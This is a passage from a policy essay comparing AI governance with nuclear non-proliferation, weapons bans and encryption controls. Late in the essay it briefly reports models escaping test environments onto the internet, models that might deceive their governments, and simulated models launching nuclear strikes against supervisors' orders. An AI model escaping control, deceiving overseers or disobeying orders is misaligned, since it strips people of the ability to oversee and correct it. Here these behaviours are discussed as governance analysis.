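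Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic programme on nuclear risks, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. The things that affected their decisions all have some counterpart in AI:

| What limited the spread | How it worked | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Only special plants can make enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
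| Export controls | From 1974, suppliers agreed which exports needed safeguards | American limits on chip sales |
| Alliances | Countries with a nuclear-armed protector had less need of a bomb | Protection by an ally and access to its AI |
| Sanctions and force | Cheats risked isolation or air strikes | Sanctions, or sabotage of data centres |
| Norms | Most governments came to see little value in having the bomb | Very little so far |

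Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. Scarce material and export controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, which were poor and very determined. Alliances seem to have mattered more. Of the eight countries on the 1963 list, West Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection and built no bombs. China, India, Israel and South Africa had no comparably reliable protector, and all four built bombs. But neutral Sweden gave up its programme, and Britain and France built bombs despite belonging to NATO.

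Robichaud suspects that norms may have mattered most. This is hard to test, because a country that already has an ally's protection gives up little by disapproving of the bomb. He also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had little effect until India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 persuaded governments to tighten controls. He tells people who worry about AI not to despair if the first rules are weak. But governments took about three decades to strengthen the nuclear rules, and open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a few months, so there may be less time to strengthen rules for AI.

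Chips are a weaker choke point than uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. A country that copies a finished model also doesn't need the chips to train one.

Alliances may be easier to imitate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own AI, share its benefits widely and keep chips from states that stayed out. A small country might well accept, but nobody could offer the United States or China enough protection to make them give up their own AI. The two nuclear superpowers kept most other countries from getting the bomb while they went on building their own, and at the end of the Cold War they had about 57,000 weapons. The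 nuclear record therefore gives reason to hope that most countries can be kept from getting a dangerous system, but not that the two leaders can be persuaded to do without it.

### Why some weapons bans hold

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts separately studied past attempts to limit weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged their findings into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Half of them concern how much armies would miss the weapon:

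- It is ineffective.
- Armies have other ways to do the same job.
- It is familiar and resembles other weapons.
- Governments have regulated it, or something like it, before.
- It is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance.
- No army has yet adopted it.

The others are that the weapon causes needless suffering, that it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, that the public campaigns against it, that governments are committed to regulation, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that others can identify violations.

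Blinding lasers met most of these conditions, and no country has used them in war. Crootof applied the same conditions to autonomous weapons and found that only one, public campaigning, favoured a ban. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) also thought governments were unlikely to agree to meaningful limits soon.

According to Scharre and Lamberth's CNAS paper, both scholars treat effectiveness as the most important condition. But Scharre and Lamberth note that armies have mostly given up poison gas even though it is useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. A country can also have selfish reasons to give up a weapon even if other countries keep it. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

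The models on GenAI.mil are poor candidates for a ban by Crootof's list, because they are useful, new and already in wide use. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits the list much better, since it is narrow and armies would give up little. Superintelligence is a mixed case. No army has it yet, which makes a ban easier, but governments that believe it would be decisive will expect it to be the most effective weapon ever made.

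### Four other technologies

In his RAND study, Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies and picked out the features that affect how easily governments can control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
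| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's comparison lists "no" for military uses of genetic engineering. That looks wrong, since Soviet scientists tried to use it to make antibiotic-resistant germs for war, but Vermeer deliberately left biological weapons out of the comparison.

He thinks nuclear-style control would suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers shared rules like the ones biologists adopted at Asilomar. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as the United States did with the internet. In late 2026 AI fits the first two descriptions at once, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model but anyone can download GLM-5.3.

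Encryption is the closest precedent for AI that can be downloaded. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until around the end of the 1990s. Vermeer thinks the restrictions probably did limit its spread, but the determined users the government was most worried about got it anyway. American software companies apparently lost business. The rules also led engineers to build deliberately weak encryption into products, and researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that relies mainly on controlling software or model weights.

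He also doubts that voluntary pauses work when researchers disagree about the danger. Many people who signed a 2023 call for a pause in AI research promptly ignored it.

### What is different about AI

Restraint is harder with AI than with the atomic bomb. Governments built the bomb, so a president could decide whether his country would have one, but companies build the leading AI models and would continue if the Pentagon abstained. Governments would therefore have to limit their industries as well as their armies. Company control also leaves large decisions to very few people. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release a model that others could use to harm millions. That power is a reason to regulate companies soon, whatever armies do. LaRoche and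 Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

Unlike a hydrogen bomb, a chatbot can be useful to an office worker every day. A limit on AI models would therefore deprive voters and businesses of something they value, and the loss will grow as they come to depend on the models. Controls on encryption likewise became harder to defend once banks and shops needed it. Maas observes that countries have found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing during development. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while they work on the next. Everyday usefulness makes restraint harder, though not more necessary, so any limit will be easier to introduce early.

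Copying makes restraint harder and more urgent. South Africa could dismantle its bombs, but nobody can recall an AI model once strangers have downloaded it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that governments may lose the option of restraint if they permit the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. It concludes that they would most likely have to prevent anyone from training such a model, and it also favours restraint on weaker systems that could speed up AI research. Restraint on weaker systems would probably cover some models now on sale, so it would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but thinks traditional treaties may be too slow for something that spreads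 so cheaply.

AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. York's case for waiting on the hydrogen bomb relied on the United States detecting a Soviet test in time to respond. A company usually announces a new model, but an army could use one secretly for months, and no single event would prove that a rival had reached AGI. A country that held back could not be sure of finding out in time if a rival went ahead, which makes restraint harder to justify to a nervous government.

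Hiroshima also showed the public what the bomb could do. A Foreign Affairs article that Minval Politika published in Russian argues that AI has had no such moment. Models have recently got out of test environments and onto the internet, but according to the article, these incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure for control because they have done little damage and are remote from most people's lives.

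The last difference is that AI may act on its own. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses or mishandles it, but an AI system could harm its owner even if no rival ever built one. That makes restraint more urgent and gives a country a selfish reason to hold back even if others do not. Biological weapons are the closest earlier parallel, since the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens.

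But autonomy also makes agreements harder to keep. Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, point out that a government cannot vouch for a model that might deceive it. They cite simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and conclude that each country should want even its enemies to keep people in charge. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported it as a false alarm.

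### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Fujimoto and Benz published their defence of the nuclear comparison in June 2026. They argue that the dangers are of similar size, that the Cold War is the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas. They concede that companies lead AI development, that models are digital and that progress is much faster than it was with nuclear weapons. They also acknowledge critics who think arms control can expose a country's weaknesses, or even make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power.

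Hatz offers a broader defence of the comparison after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She finds that many of their arguments do not depend on AI being like nuclear technology. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others use the plans of 1946 to show that serious people once considered very ambitious schemes. On this view, even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

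The critics in Foreign Affairs object mainly to using nuclear control as a template. They say AI is harder to track and has far more uses, and that people exaggerate how well nuclear control has worked. Their last point gained support in February 2026, when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired.

Hatz and these critics disagree less than they seem to, because she does not propose copying nuclear institutions. Fujimoto and Benz come closer to proposing that when they suggest that governments could limit computing power for military AI alone. They expect danger to rise with computing power more reliably in military AI than in civilian AI. They have not tested this, and it seems doubtful, because an army could use very little computing power to adapt a finished commercial model for picking targets, whereas a country needs more uranium to make more bombs.

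Comparing AI to the bomb can also encourage a race, because people may conclude that their country should get AI first. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the contest over AI "Manhattan Project 2".

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws the opposite conclusion. The historian compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and calls for détente and arms control with China. He thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the Iran campaign but still frightened America's rivals. In his view, Chinese leaders might now respond by trying to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories, perhaps without an invasion.

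Ferguson calls his analogy imperfect, and its main fault is probably the timescale. In June he expected that only the United States would have models like Mythos for at least six months. GLM-5.3 reached similar abilities in about five months. Truman could not reach an agreement with Stalin even in four years of atomic monopoly. A government whose lead lasts five months would have to start negotiating before it had the lead.
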